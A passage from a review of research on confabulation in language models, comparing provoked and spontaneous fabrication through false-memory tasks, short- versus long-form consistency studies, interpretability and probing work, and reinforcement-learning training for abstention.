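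Like a form with required fields, this procedure did not let the person reply "I don't know", so the collection cannot show how often people choose to fabricate. It does show how they fill a gap when they must answer, often with terms from the right subject or a closely related one. All the false answers came from one person, so other people may fabricate differently.

Two projects try to provoke confabulation more systematically. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar collected 608 replies by the small model Llama 3.1 8B to prompts designed to produce errors. Three students judged that 59% of the replies contained confabulation, and sorted these into eight types, including replies to demands for precision, false assumptions and appeals to authority. Confabulation was less common when the model had earlier conversation to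 draw on. Because of how the prompts were chosen, the 59% can't be compared with a rate for ordinary use.

Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, propose giving people and models parallel tasks with ambiguous or misleading cues. They expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague, but do not yet have results. Usman found that a precise form produced more fabrication than an open question. Both could hold, because a prompt can be vague about what it wants and still leave no room to decline. Future experiments should therefore vary vagueness and room to decline separately.

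Psychologists have a much older method for producing false memories, the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task. People study a list such as *bed, rest, tired, dream*, and many later remember *sleep*, a related word (the "lure") that was not on it. Models usually make this error less often than people do. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) compared models with people who accepted lures 70% of the time, and found that larger models did not make this error as people do. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of lures and 5.3% of other unlisted words. Two small open-weight models rejected every lure.

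*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared 54 open-weight models with published results from people. The models accepted 45.1% of the trap words, against 76.5% for people. But they did far worse than people on a version of the California Verbal Learning Test, the word-list test that Schnider and colleagues used to measure provoked confabulation. When given cues, the models produced an average of 19.17 words that were not on the list, against 1.08 for healthy people.

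This happened even though the list stayed in the models' input, so they could have copied the right words. A model may give many wrong words because it misunderstands the task, and Hou and colleagues warn that their results do not measure memory over time. High intrusion counts therefore can't mean the same thing in models as in patients, who no longer have the list in front of them.

Models behave more like people when they can't look back at the list. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) studied models that can look back at each earlier token and also keep a compressed summary of the text. When the models could only look back, they correctly answered that *sleep* was not on the list. When they had only the summary, they often said it was, but they rarely accepted unrelated words. The summary had kept the general meaning of the list but not the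 exact words.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) found a similar effect without prompting a language model. It represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, and counted a word as remembered if its list was close enough to those of the studied words. At a threshold that excluded every unrelated word, 58.3% of the trap words passed, close to the human rate of about 55%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since another way of representing the words could give a different figure.

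These results fit Kopelman's view that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory. They also suggest why a model can be reliable about a document in its input but invent someone's birthday, since training leaves it with only a compressed record of the training text. But in all these tasks the examiner asks about particular words or requests the list, so the tasks can't show whether a weak memory also produces false details that nobody requested.

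### Sorting answers by their manner

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies Kopelman's two types of confabulation to a language model. It starts from the common criticism that accuracy scores don't distinguish refusals from invented answers.

To separate such cases, the study turns three features of confabulating patients into measurements:

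- **Confidence of delivery:** the study uses entropy, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token.
- **Elaboration:** a ratio stands in for how much narrative the model builds around its answer.
- **Failure to monitor oneself:** the study measures the gap between the confidence that the model reports and its actual confidence.

Confident, elaborate and coherent fabrications count as spontaneous, and briefer wrong answers as provoked.

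The study compared 200 replies to trivia questions from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without reasoning, the text that some models write to work through a problem before answering. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question. It got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. The study labelled the confabulations as spontaneous on 29% of the questions and provoked on 37%. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right.

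Every wrong answer to these questions counts as provoked if answers are sorted by trigger, so Schnider's objection to sorting by manner applies here too. The results also don't show that elaborate replies have a different cause from brief ones. The automatic labels agreed fairly well with 50 that people had assigned (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). That is evidence that software can recognise these manners of speaking, but it doesn't show that the names fit them.

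The clinical labels are also unnecessary for the study's main finding. A benchmark that counts wrong answers and refusals separately would show the same change. On AA-Omniscience's net score, for instance, the model would get about −49 with reasoning on if only the replies labelled as confabulations counted as wrong. With reasoning off, it would get at least −25, because at most 28% of its answers were wrong.

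Reasoning doesn't always make a cautious model fabricate. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked models unanswerable questions about videos, and reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash 4 to 13 percentage points better at abstaining. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro less room to reason barely changed how well it judged when to answer, but its confabulations more often involved inventing something in the video. In the code study, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters fabricated on 68% of impossible requests, compared with 37% for a model of the same size without reasoning. But MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate, also uses reasoning. How developers train a model to reason probably matters more than whether it reasons.

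Elaboration could still help researchers find spontaneous fabrication if they looked at individual claims. Chatbots gave a wrong title for Kalai's dissertation and added a wrong year, and a single label for the whole reply wouldn't distinguish the two errors. The elaboration ratio wouldn't either, since adding a correct year makes a reply just as elaborate.

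## Experiments that compare a fact asked alone with the same fact in a longer text

A chatbot that adds a wrong year to an answer may not have learned the right year, or it may have learned it and still written the wrong one. One way to find out is to ask for the year separately. Several research teams have tested the same model on the same fact, both in a standalone question and within a longer text, and compared the results.

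Suppose the town hall in Tarnholt opened in 1874. A model may give the right year both when asked for it alone and when writing a longer text, in only one of these settings, or in neither.

| | Right in the longer text | Wrong in the longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked alone | The model has the fact and retrieves it in both settings | The model has the fact, but fails to retrieve it in the longer text |
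| Wrong when asked alone | The surrounding text helps the model retrieve a fact that the question does not bring out | The model lacks the fact, or cannot retrieve it in either setting |

A right year in one setting and a wrong year in the other is evidence of failed retrieval, although the right answer may have been a guess. Two wrong answers are harder to interpret, because a model can have stored a fact but fail to produce it in either setting.

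A double dissociation between models would require two models with opposite patterns on the same facts. For example, one might get 20% of the facts right only when asked about each alone and 2% right only in the longer text, while the other had these percentages reversed. The results of Miao and Kearns suggest that even this pattern would not prove separate causes. It would still show that a model's score on questions is a poor guide to how reliable its longer texts are.

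### Five facts in one request

The most direct test is SLAQ, which ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) present in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most viewed in their categories and half among the least viewed. For each article, a language model wrote five short questions and one long query that listed all five. One long query, for example, is a request to discuss the Punic Wars, including when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with.

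Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the 600 long queries and the 3,000 short questions separately. Another model judged whether each fact was right. Most models got 30 to 50% of the facts right in either format. All but the two smallest did better on facts asked alone, so there was no clear double dissociation between models.

Each model was either right in both settings or wrong in both on 73 to 78% of the facts. Two different wrong dates count as agreement, because ul Islam and colleagues compare only whether the answers are correct. They also subtract the share of facts wrong in both settings from the share right in both, which gives between −1 and −51 percentage points. For a model with 75% agreement, a difference of −1 means that 37% of the facts were right in both settings and 38% were wrong in both. A difference of −51 means that 12% were right in both and 63% were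 wrong in both.

ul Islam and colleagues conclude from the similar agreement figures that consistency does not improve with scale. But unrelated answers would also agree some of the time. If a model is right half the time in each format, chance alone produces 50% agreement, and if it is right a quarter of the time, about 63%. An agreement of 75% is therefore further above chance for the more accurate model.

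Some of the disagreement probably comes from the judge, which differed from a human annotator on 8% of the short answers and about 5% of the facts in long answers. If these differences were independent mistakes by the judge, about 12% of the facts a model answered consistently would look inconsistent. The judge also marked missing facts as wrong, so SLAQ measures accuracy, not how often models fabricate.

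Most of the mismatches were facts that a model got right when asked alone and wrong in the long answer. Mismatches in the other direction can still be common. For example, if 25% of the facts were mismatches and accuracy differed by 5 points, 15% of the facts would be right only when asked alone and 10% would be right only in the long answer.

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact listed in the query to 30.1% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the load of handling several requests at once. The model that wrote the questions may instead have tended to put the easiest one first. Accuracy on the same fifth questions when asked alone would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports accuracy by position only for the long answers.

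Right and wrong answers also came in runs. The next answer was right 45% of the time after a right answer, and 57% of the time after four right answers in a row. It was right 30% of the time after a wrong answer, and 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row.

Differences between topics could produce such runs even if no answer affected the next. Suppose a model gets each fact right 60% of the time on popular topics and 20% of the time on obscure ones, whatever its other answers were. Four right answers in a row nearly always mean the topic is popular, so the fifth answer is right about 60% of the time. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, and the next answer is right 24% of the time. These hypothetical rates are very close to the measured ones, so the runs can't show whether one error leads to another.

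### The components behind each answer

ul Islam and colleagues also compared what happened inside the models. They switched off one component at a time, either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. They then measured how much this lowered the model's score for each token of the answer. Starting with the most important components, they assembled a set just large enough to restore 90% of the score. Researchers call such a set a circuit.

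They did this for 240 facts in four small Qwen models. The models had answered half of the facts correctly in both settings and the other half in only one. The two circuits shared 31.6% of their combined components for facts answered correctly in both settings, compared with 27.2% for the others. A simple classifier used six measures of similarity to tell which group a fact belonged to. Its accuracy was 78% according to the paper's summary and 76% according to the results section, compared with 50% for guessing.

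This doesn't show that a different circuit caused the mistakes. When only one of two answers is right, the answers usually contain different words, and a model may need different components to produce different words. Facts with the same wrong answer in both settings would have been a useful control, but the experiment left out facts that a model got wrong twice. The classifier also needs both answers, so it can't predict whether a question will produce inconsistent results.

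More fundamentally, SLAQ does not measure spontaneous fabrication. The long query asks for each of the five facts, and the instructions tell the model to provide nothing else, so any fabrication among the scored facts is provoked. SLAQ tests how well a model handles five requests at once.

### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

An earlier experiment came closer to testing claims that models volunteer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, one set for each of these problems: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified their answer. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on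 83%.

For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model to make further mistakes that it would otherwise avoid. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised an average of 67.37% of its false supporting claims as false when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87.03%. ChatGPT's rate varied from 37% for prime numbers to 97% for flights.

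"No" is a complete answer to whether 9677 is prime, so the false multiplication the model added is a spontaneous fabrication. Zhang and colleagues then asked about the multiplication separately, which made it a requested fact. But they followed up only false claims, so in every result the model was either wrong in both settings or right only when asked alone. The correct answer to most follow-up questions was also "no", so a model that tended to say no would have done well without knowing the facts.

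When Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to think step by step, the error rate fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a claim that GPT-4 rejected when asked about it separately.

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) found a similar effect of early mistakes. The researchers collected 111 replies in which a model had answered a SimpleQA question wrongly and added claims that built on the mistake. When they replaced the wrong answer with the correct one and had the model continue from there, the share of replies with a later error dropped from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, substituting a different wrong answer reduced errors about as much. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the models also failed when asked the questions again in isolation, getting only 2 of the 111 right.

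The models in this experiment mostly lacked the fact, whereas those in the 2023 study could often recognise their mistakes. The choice of questions probably explains the difference, because SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts, while the flight questions in the 2023 study included the list of flights. Part of the drop in errors may also come from selection, because Sadi and colleagues kept only replies in which a wrong answer had led to further claims. Almost any new continuation would probably contain fewer errors. They didn't ask the models about the later, volunteered claims separately.

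In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in open-ended texts. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. To reduce the influence of difficult topics, Chakrabarti repeated the analysis using only texts that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. These texts can still differ in difficulty, so the control is incomplete.

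Bigger models were less likely to make a false claim, whether the previous claim was true or false, so the paper's description of them as less reliable is misleading. The chance of a false claim after a true one, which Chakrabarti calls the "spontaneous" rate, fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives the chance after a false claim, which fell from about 80% to about 50%. Errors became more common towards the end of a text. On one set of prompts, the share of claims that were false rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end for the largest Qwen3 model, and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest. The largest model's accuracy fell more within a text but was still far higher at the end.

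The clearest evidence that length and earlier errors have separate effects on accuracy comes from tasks that don't involve recalling facts. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where only one long answer is correct. They altered earlier parts of the answer and found that errors there made later errors more likely. A longer answer also reduced accuracy, though only up to a limit. The overall accuracy of the preceding text mattered more than whether the last few items were right.

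### Correcting a draft with separate questions

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used the difference between what a model writes in a longer text and what it answers when asked about a fact alone to correct mistakes. ChatGPT, for example, listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered Chicago when asked where she was born. In their method, a model writes a draft, writes questions that check it, answers them separately and then revises the draft.

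Dhuliawala and colleagues tested an older model, Llama 65B, on 56 requests to list people of a certain profession born in a certain city. Only about 17% of the names it listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the longer answer, because the list required recalling people from a city, whereas each check required recalling a city from a person.

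The method raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%, mainly by deleting wrong ones. On average, wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, for which the prompt requested no particular facts, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the total number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography had roughly seven unsupported facts before revision and three or four after. Asking separate questions can therefore help remove falsehoods that the model volunteered, but these scores measure the revised text, not how often the separate answers were right.

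On a harder list task, open checking questions led to better lists than yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the statement in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. This tendency would have lowered ChatGPT's scores in the snowballing experiment, so it is less likely that the model did well there merely by saying no.

### Facts that a model recalls only in context

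Google researchers have found strong evidence that a longer text can also help. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In one setting, the model received the article up to the point where the fact appeared, and had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. In the other, it answered questions about the fact without the article.

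GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models reproduced 95 to 98% of the facts in context. Without reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when asked directly. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models could reproduce in context but not recall directly.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a model had to succeed on only one of two tasks with the article, but had to answer all four questions correctly without it. Two of those questions also reversed the fact. They might ask which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club, for example, instead of where Oasis played its first show. When answering directly, GPT-5 recalled 74% of the facts it could reproduce in context if the questions reversed them. It recalled 82.9% if the questions followed the article's order, so it still missed about 17% without the reversed questions.

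Models had the most trouble with rare facts when they had to answer without the article. Gemini 3 Pro reproduced 94.5% of facts from little-read pages in context, almost as many as from popular pages (99.5%). Of the facts it could reproduce, it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. SLAQ interprets two wrong answers as a gap in knowledge. This result weakens that interpretation, at least for stronger models, because neither of SLAQ's settings provides such a helpful context.

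The helpful text in this experiment was an accurate article written by people. A model writing its own biography also has to generate the context, and an early mistake could make it less likely to state the right fact. The completion task also forces the model to state the fact, so it doesn't show which facts the model would include on its own.

### Admitting ignorance in both settings

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, compared how often models say they are unsure in the two settings, using about 4,000 long prompts and more than 20,000 short ones. The long prompts request a text about a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease, and list the details to cover. The short prompts ask for the same details one at a time. Yang and colleagues listed the details so that models would write about the same things and be easier to compare, but as a result they scored only details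 that the prompts requested.

All prompts included an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model was unsure of. A detail counted as unknown if a model gave no right answer in five attempts. All ten models, which are now old, expressed uncertainty about fewer than 10% of unknown details, both when asked for a detail alone and in longer texts. Eight did so more often when asked for a detail alone, but GPT-4 did so more often in longer texts (6%, against 3% alone).

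Training made a much larger difference. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B expressed uncertainty about details it did not know.

| Training examples | Asked alone | In the longer text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Short answers | 38.6% | 13.4% |
| Long answers | 71.3% | 40.7% |

Training on short answers carried over only partly to longer texts, and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. This supports the prediction that a model could learn to abstain when asked for a birthday but still state a false one in a biography. Training on long answers helped in both settings, so there is no sign of a double dissociation. The extra caution also reduced the share of known details that Llama gave correctly in longer texts, from 81.6% before training to 57.6% after.

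### Claims that nobody requested

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) comes closest to comparing claims a model was asked for with claims it volunteered. Models wrote biographies and answers on broader topics without being told what to cover. Each model then split its own text into separate claims, wrote up to three questions about each claim and answered them in a new session, where it could not see the text. In one case, a model gave a historical figure the wrong profession and invented a life story to match. When asked about the profession alone, it gave inconsistent answers.

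The model also estimated how much its answers contradicted what it had written. The average estimate was about 7% for GPT-4o and 32% for Mistral on biographies, and about 3% and 9% on broader topics. Fan and colleagues suggest that the biographies were harder because many of their subjects were obscure.

These figures measure consistency, not truth, so they can't be used to fill in the four cells. A false claim that the model repeats when asked counts as fully consistent, and a contradiction may mean that the text, the answer, or both were wrong.

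For requested facts, the evidence is strongest for the two cells where one answer is right and the other is wrong. Small models often get a fact right alone and wrong in a longer answer, and leading models often recall a fact only when the context helps. The cell for two wrong answers is large for obscure facts, but it includes both facts the model doesn't know and facts it knows but fails to retrieve. No study here has filled all four cells for volunteered claims by checking both the claim and the separate answer against the facts. The snowballing experiment used volunteered claims but followed up only on false ones, so it can't show how often a model volunteers a true claim and then gets the same fact wrong when asked.

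## Evidence from model internals and from training

Error rates can't show whether provoked and spontaneous fabrication have the same cause inside a model. Researchers can also look at the numbers a model computes as it writes, change those numbers, or retrain the model and see which errors become rarer. SLAQ compared circuits, but only for requested facts. Most other work has the same limit because it starts from a question that the model either answers or declines.

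### How a familiar name leads to an answer

At each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, analysed them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a sentiment.

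Researchers had Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some of the model's internal features were active almost only at the end of known names, and others almost only at the end of unknown ones. The best features made this distinction for all four types of entity. For example, a feature for known names responded to the film *12 Angry Men*, and one for unknown names responded to the invented *20 Angry Men*.

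The researchers then steered the model by changing its activations while it was running. When they added a large amount of the unknown-name feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. The model normally declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, but with the known-name feature added it answered 1 August 1994.

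Researchers at Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default.
2. A name in the question activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen this tendency.
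3. If the name is familiar, other features suppress both groups, and the model answers.
4. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact, the suppression can still happen, and the model gives a plausible guess.

Claude declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it did not recognise the name, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

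### What changes when nobody has asked

This account explains why a model answers a question instead of declining it. The examples have short answers, and the model's first few words, such as "I apologize", show whether it is answering or declining. Lindsey and colleagues also tried an unfinished sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the conversation format, and the model completed it with "Pickleball". The input was not a question, but almost any natural continuation would name a sport, so the model was still inventing something to fill a gap in the input.

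Spontaneous fabrication arises differently. Suppose a model writing a short history of Tarnholt invents a Mayor Crale. The user never typed Crale's name, so features for unfamiliar names can respond to it only once the model has begun to write it. By then the model is mid-paragraph, where an apology would be out of place, and it could have avoided the fabrication only by writing about something else.

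Methods that act only on the question may therefore miss such errors. For example, *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) trains a model to separate questions it can answer from those it can't, using activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of the history.

The Karpathy case may be closer to what happens in long texts. In a biography of a famous person, the name is familiar throughout, but the model may not know many of the details. If a familiar name is enough to suppress the model's caution, the model could fabricate any detail it doesn't know.

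Parts of the mechanism could also work without a question. Ferrando and colleagues found that the features they identified were active in plain statements, such as "I just watched the movie 20 Angry Men". When the model had to complete a sentence, adding the unknown-name feature weakened attention to the name in the later components that normally retrieve facts about it. Separate mechanisms might therefore control whether a model retrieves a fact, requested or not, and whether it declines a question. Testing this would require tracing how a model produces false details that nobody asked for, which neither study did.

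### How far steering supports the account

Steering can change a model's behaviour without revealing how the model normally works. Ferrando and colleagues added a quantity about twice as large as the activations, and a change of that size may have effects that never occur in ordinary use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this possibility with the same features. Strong steering raised the share of 400 unknown-entity questions that Gemma 2 2B declined from 33% to 79%. On 400 other questions, setting the unknown-name feature near the top of its normal range raised the share declined by only 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

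They also exchanged feature values between matched questions. Gemma normally declined questions about unknown entities 28 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from a question about an unknown entity to the matching question about a known one reproduced only 12% of that difference, about 3 points, and this too could have been due to chance.

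Familiarity still seems to matter, but no single feature controls whether the model declines. Che and Li calculated a broader direction, the average difference in activations between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from unknown to known entities reproduced 89% of the normal difference in declining between the two groups. Removing the direction from unknown entities eliminated only 7% of that difference, so the model probably has other ways of producing the same behaviour. In Gemma the corresponding figures were 27% and 61%. Lindsey and colleagues had also warned that their account was incomplete. They needed strong interventions to see interesting effects, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan.

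Not all models decline by default, either. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave three small models 784 factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B declined only questions about events after its training data ended. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which behaviour is the default.

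Kazei then steered Qwen on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. A push nearly as large as the activations made 97% of the replies open with words typical of its refusals, such as "As of". Only 30% ended as refusals, and most of the others gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a push of similar relative size turned 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with at most 20% for random directions. A much stronger push turned 87% into refusals.

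These results suggest that the refusal direction mainly controls how a reply begins, which makes it a poor candidate for controlling false details in the middle of a biography. Pushing Qwen the other way turned most of its refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of its correct answers correct, so the direction had little effect on whether the model could retrieve a fact.

Kazei searched 32,768 features for one that marked fabrication itself and found none. Wrong answers were instead associated with particular topics and phrasings. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) did find directions associated with inventing facts about unknown entities, and steering along them changed models' behaviour. A direction can combine many features, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

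A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated made-up names from real ones but pushed the output towards fabrication. When a prompt asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model's most likely next token was "Nor", the start of the made-up name. Removing the direction barely changed this prediction.

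Some researchers have found different kinds of fabrication inside models, but they classify these by the model's knowledge, not by whether a question provoked the fabrication. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by knowledge and certainty, and reports that steering affects its types differently. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers trained models to refuse questions that produced one type of hallucination, whose activations were similar from case to case. The models then refused only 28% of questions that produced another type, whose activations varied with the subject. Both types came from questions, so provoked fabrication may have more than one internal cause, as Nahum and colleagues suspected in patients.

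### Reading fabrication inside long texts

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of fabrication at every token of a long text. They had models write detailed answers on many topics. A second model with web search then marked names, dates, citations and similar items as supported or fabricated, and each token in an item was given that item's label.

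With these labels they trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The simplest kind calculates, for each token,

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations at that token, from a layer near the end of the model. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight in *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the sum into a probability. An item's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because often only one of them is wrong. For example, the error in "born in 2002" may be entirely in the last two digits.

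The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated item scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5. On long texts by Llama 3.3 70B, simple probes reached 0.87, and probes trained together with small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning, reached 0.71.

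The better probe caught 72% of fabricated items at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. In a text with 80 true and 20 false items, it would catch about 14 of the false items and wrongly flag 8 of the true ones. The activations therefore contain much information about which details are false, but not enough for a reliable filter.

Every prompt from the main sets ended with a request for "as many specific details and examples as possible". The false details were partly a response to that request, so these texts don't represent purely spontaneous fabrication.

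### Why the probes transfer better in one direction

Obeso and colleagues also trained simple probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using either long texts or short trivia answers. On trivia answers, the long-text probes scored less than 0.05 AUC below the trivia probes. On long texts, the trivia probes scored about 0.10 AUC below the long-text probes, and training on more trivia examples did not close the gap.

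One possible explanation is that separate mechanisms produce false short answers and false details in long texts. A probe trained on short answers would then miss some of the errors in a biography. Probes trained on long texts should also have trouble with short answers, but they had very little. This explanation could still hold if long texts contain both kinds of error, because probes trained on them would then learn to detect both.

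A second explanation is that the same mechanism looks different in different contexts. In trivia, the model's uncertainty about the next token alone predicted errors very well, with an AUC of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above the 0.92 of a simple probe trained on both formats. On long texts, its AUC was only 0.74. In the middle of a paragraph, many words can come next for reasons unrelated to facts. A probe trained on trivia may rely on next-token uncertainty and so do worse on long texts, even if the same mechanism causes the errors.

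Long texts are also richer training material because each contains many labelled items in different positions, while a trivia reply has only one. The number of labels probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since adding trivia examples didn't remove it, but variety could. Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in the data, though they did not test this by holding variety constant.

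Differences in context and data explain the results with fewer assumptions than two separate mechanisms do. But the probes may reveal little about mechanisms. Probes trained on one model also detected false items in other models' texts, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUC on that model's own texts. A model reading another model's text did not produce the errors in it, so the probes must partly detect false statements however they were produced. The same probe could therefore detect errors from two different mechanisms.

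A better experiment would use ordinary requests, without the demand for details, and label each item as requested or volunteered. Researchers could then train one probe on requested items and another on volunteered items, using equal numbers of each from the same texts, and test each probe on the other kind. To learn about causes, they would also have to change the activations and check whether both kinds of fabrication became rarer.

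### Training on short and long answers

If one mechanism causes both kinds of fabrication, training a model not to fabricate answers might also make its longer texts more accurate. Testing this requires training on short questions alone. Yang and colleagues did so in the UNCLE study, which measured how often models admitted uncertainty, and found that only part of the improvement carried over to longer texts.

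Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on short and long answers together. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. For short questions, a right answer scored 1 point, "I don't know" 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Guessing therefore scored higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right was above 10%. A long answer scored 1 point only if every claim in it had support, with small deductions for bad formatting and for saying too little.

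The table gives results for the version of this training that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. FActScore asks for biographies, and LongFact asks for long answers on many topics.

| | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | MiMo-7B before | MiMo-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 70.6% | 13.0% | 51.1% | 14.2% |
| Correct claims, FActScore | 28.7% | 75.7% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
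| Claims per reply, FActScore | 16.6 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Correct claims, LongFact | 89.9% | 97.3% | 84.7% | 91.2% |
| Claims per reply, LongFact | 22.6 | 14.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |

Errors fell in both formats, but each format had its own training examples, so the results can't show that caution spread from one to the other. Wang and colleagues say that it did, pointing out that Qwen learned to refuse about 30% of the biography requests and MiMo about 20%. The models may have learned to refuse directly from the reward for long answers, since a reply without claims contains no unsupported ones.

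The two trained models gave wrong answers to SimpleQA questions at almost the same rate, but they wrote very different biographies. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were wrong gives about 2 false claims per biography for Qwen and 8 for MiMo. Their scores on these short questions would have predicted this difference poorly.

The amount of correct detail lost also varied. On LongFact, Qwen's false claims per reply fell from about 2.3 to 0.4, but its correct claims fell from about 20 to 14, so it lost roughly three correct claims for each false one it avoided. In biographies, where most of its details had been false, its correct claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 although the replies were half as long.

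Another of their experiments suggests that the caution a model learns in training can depend on an instruction in the prompt. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they tested it without the instruction, it identified none of the unanswerable questions.

### What happens when the reward changes

In a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long answers alone and varied only the reward. For each request, other models listed the points that a good answer should cover. The researchers rewarded accuracy, coverage of these points, or a combination of both with a small reward for relevance.

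| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Answers with no unsupported statement | Coverage score | Factual statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Accuracy only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| Accuracy, coverage and relevance | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |

This experiment is close to the one Naboulsi called for in work on fake citations. Rewarding coverage without checking facts more than doubled the number of statements and halved the share of fully supported answers. That fits the prediction that models produce more spontaneous falsehoods when graders reward detail and don't check it. But some of the added statements covered points the user had requested, so not all the added errors were spontaneous.

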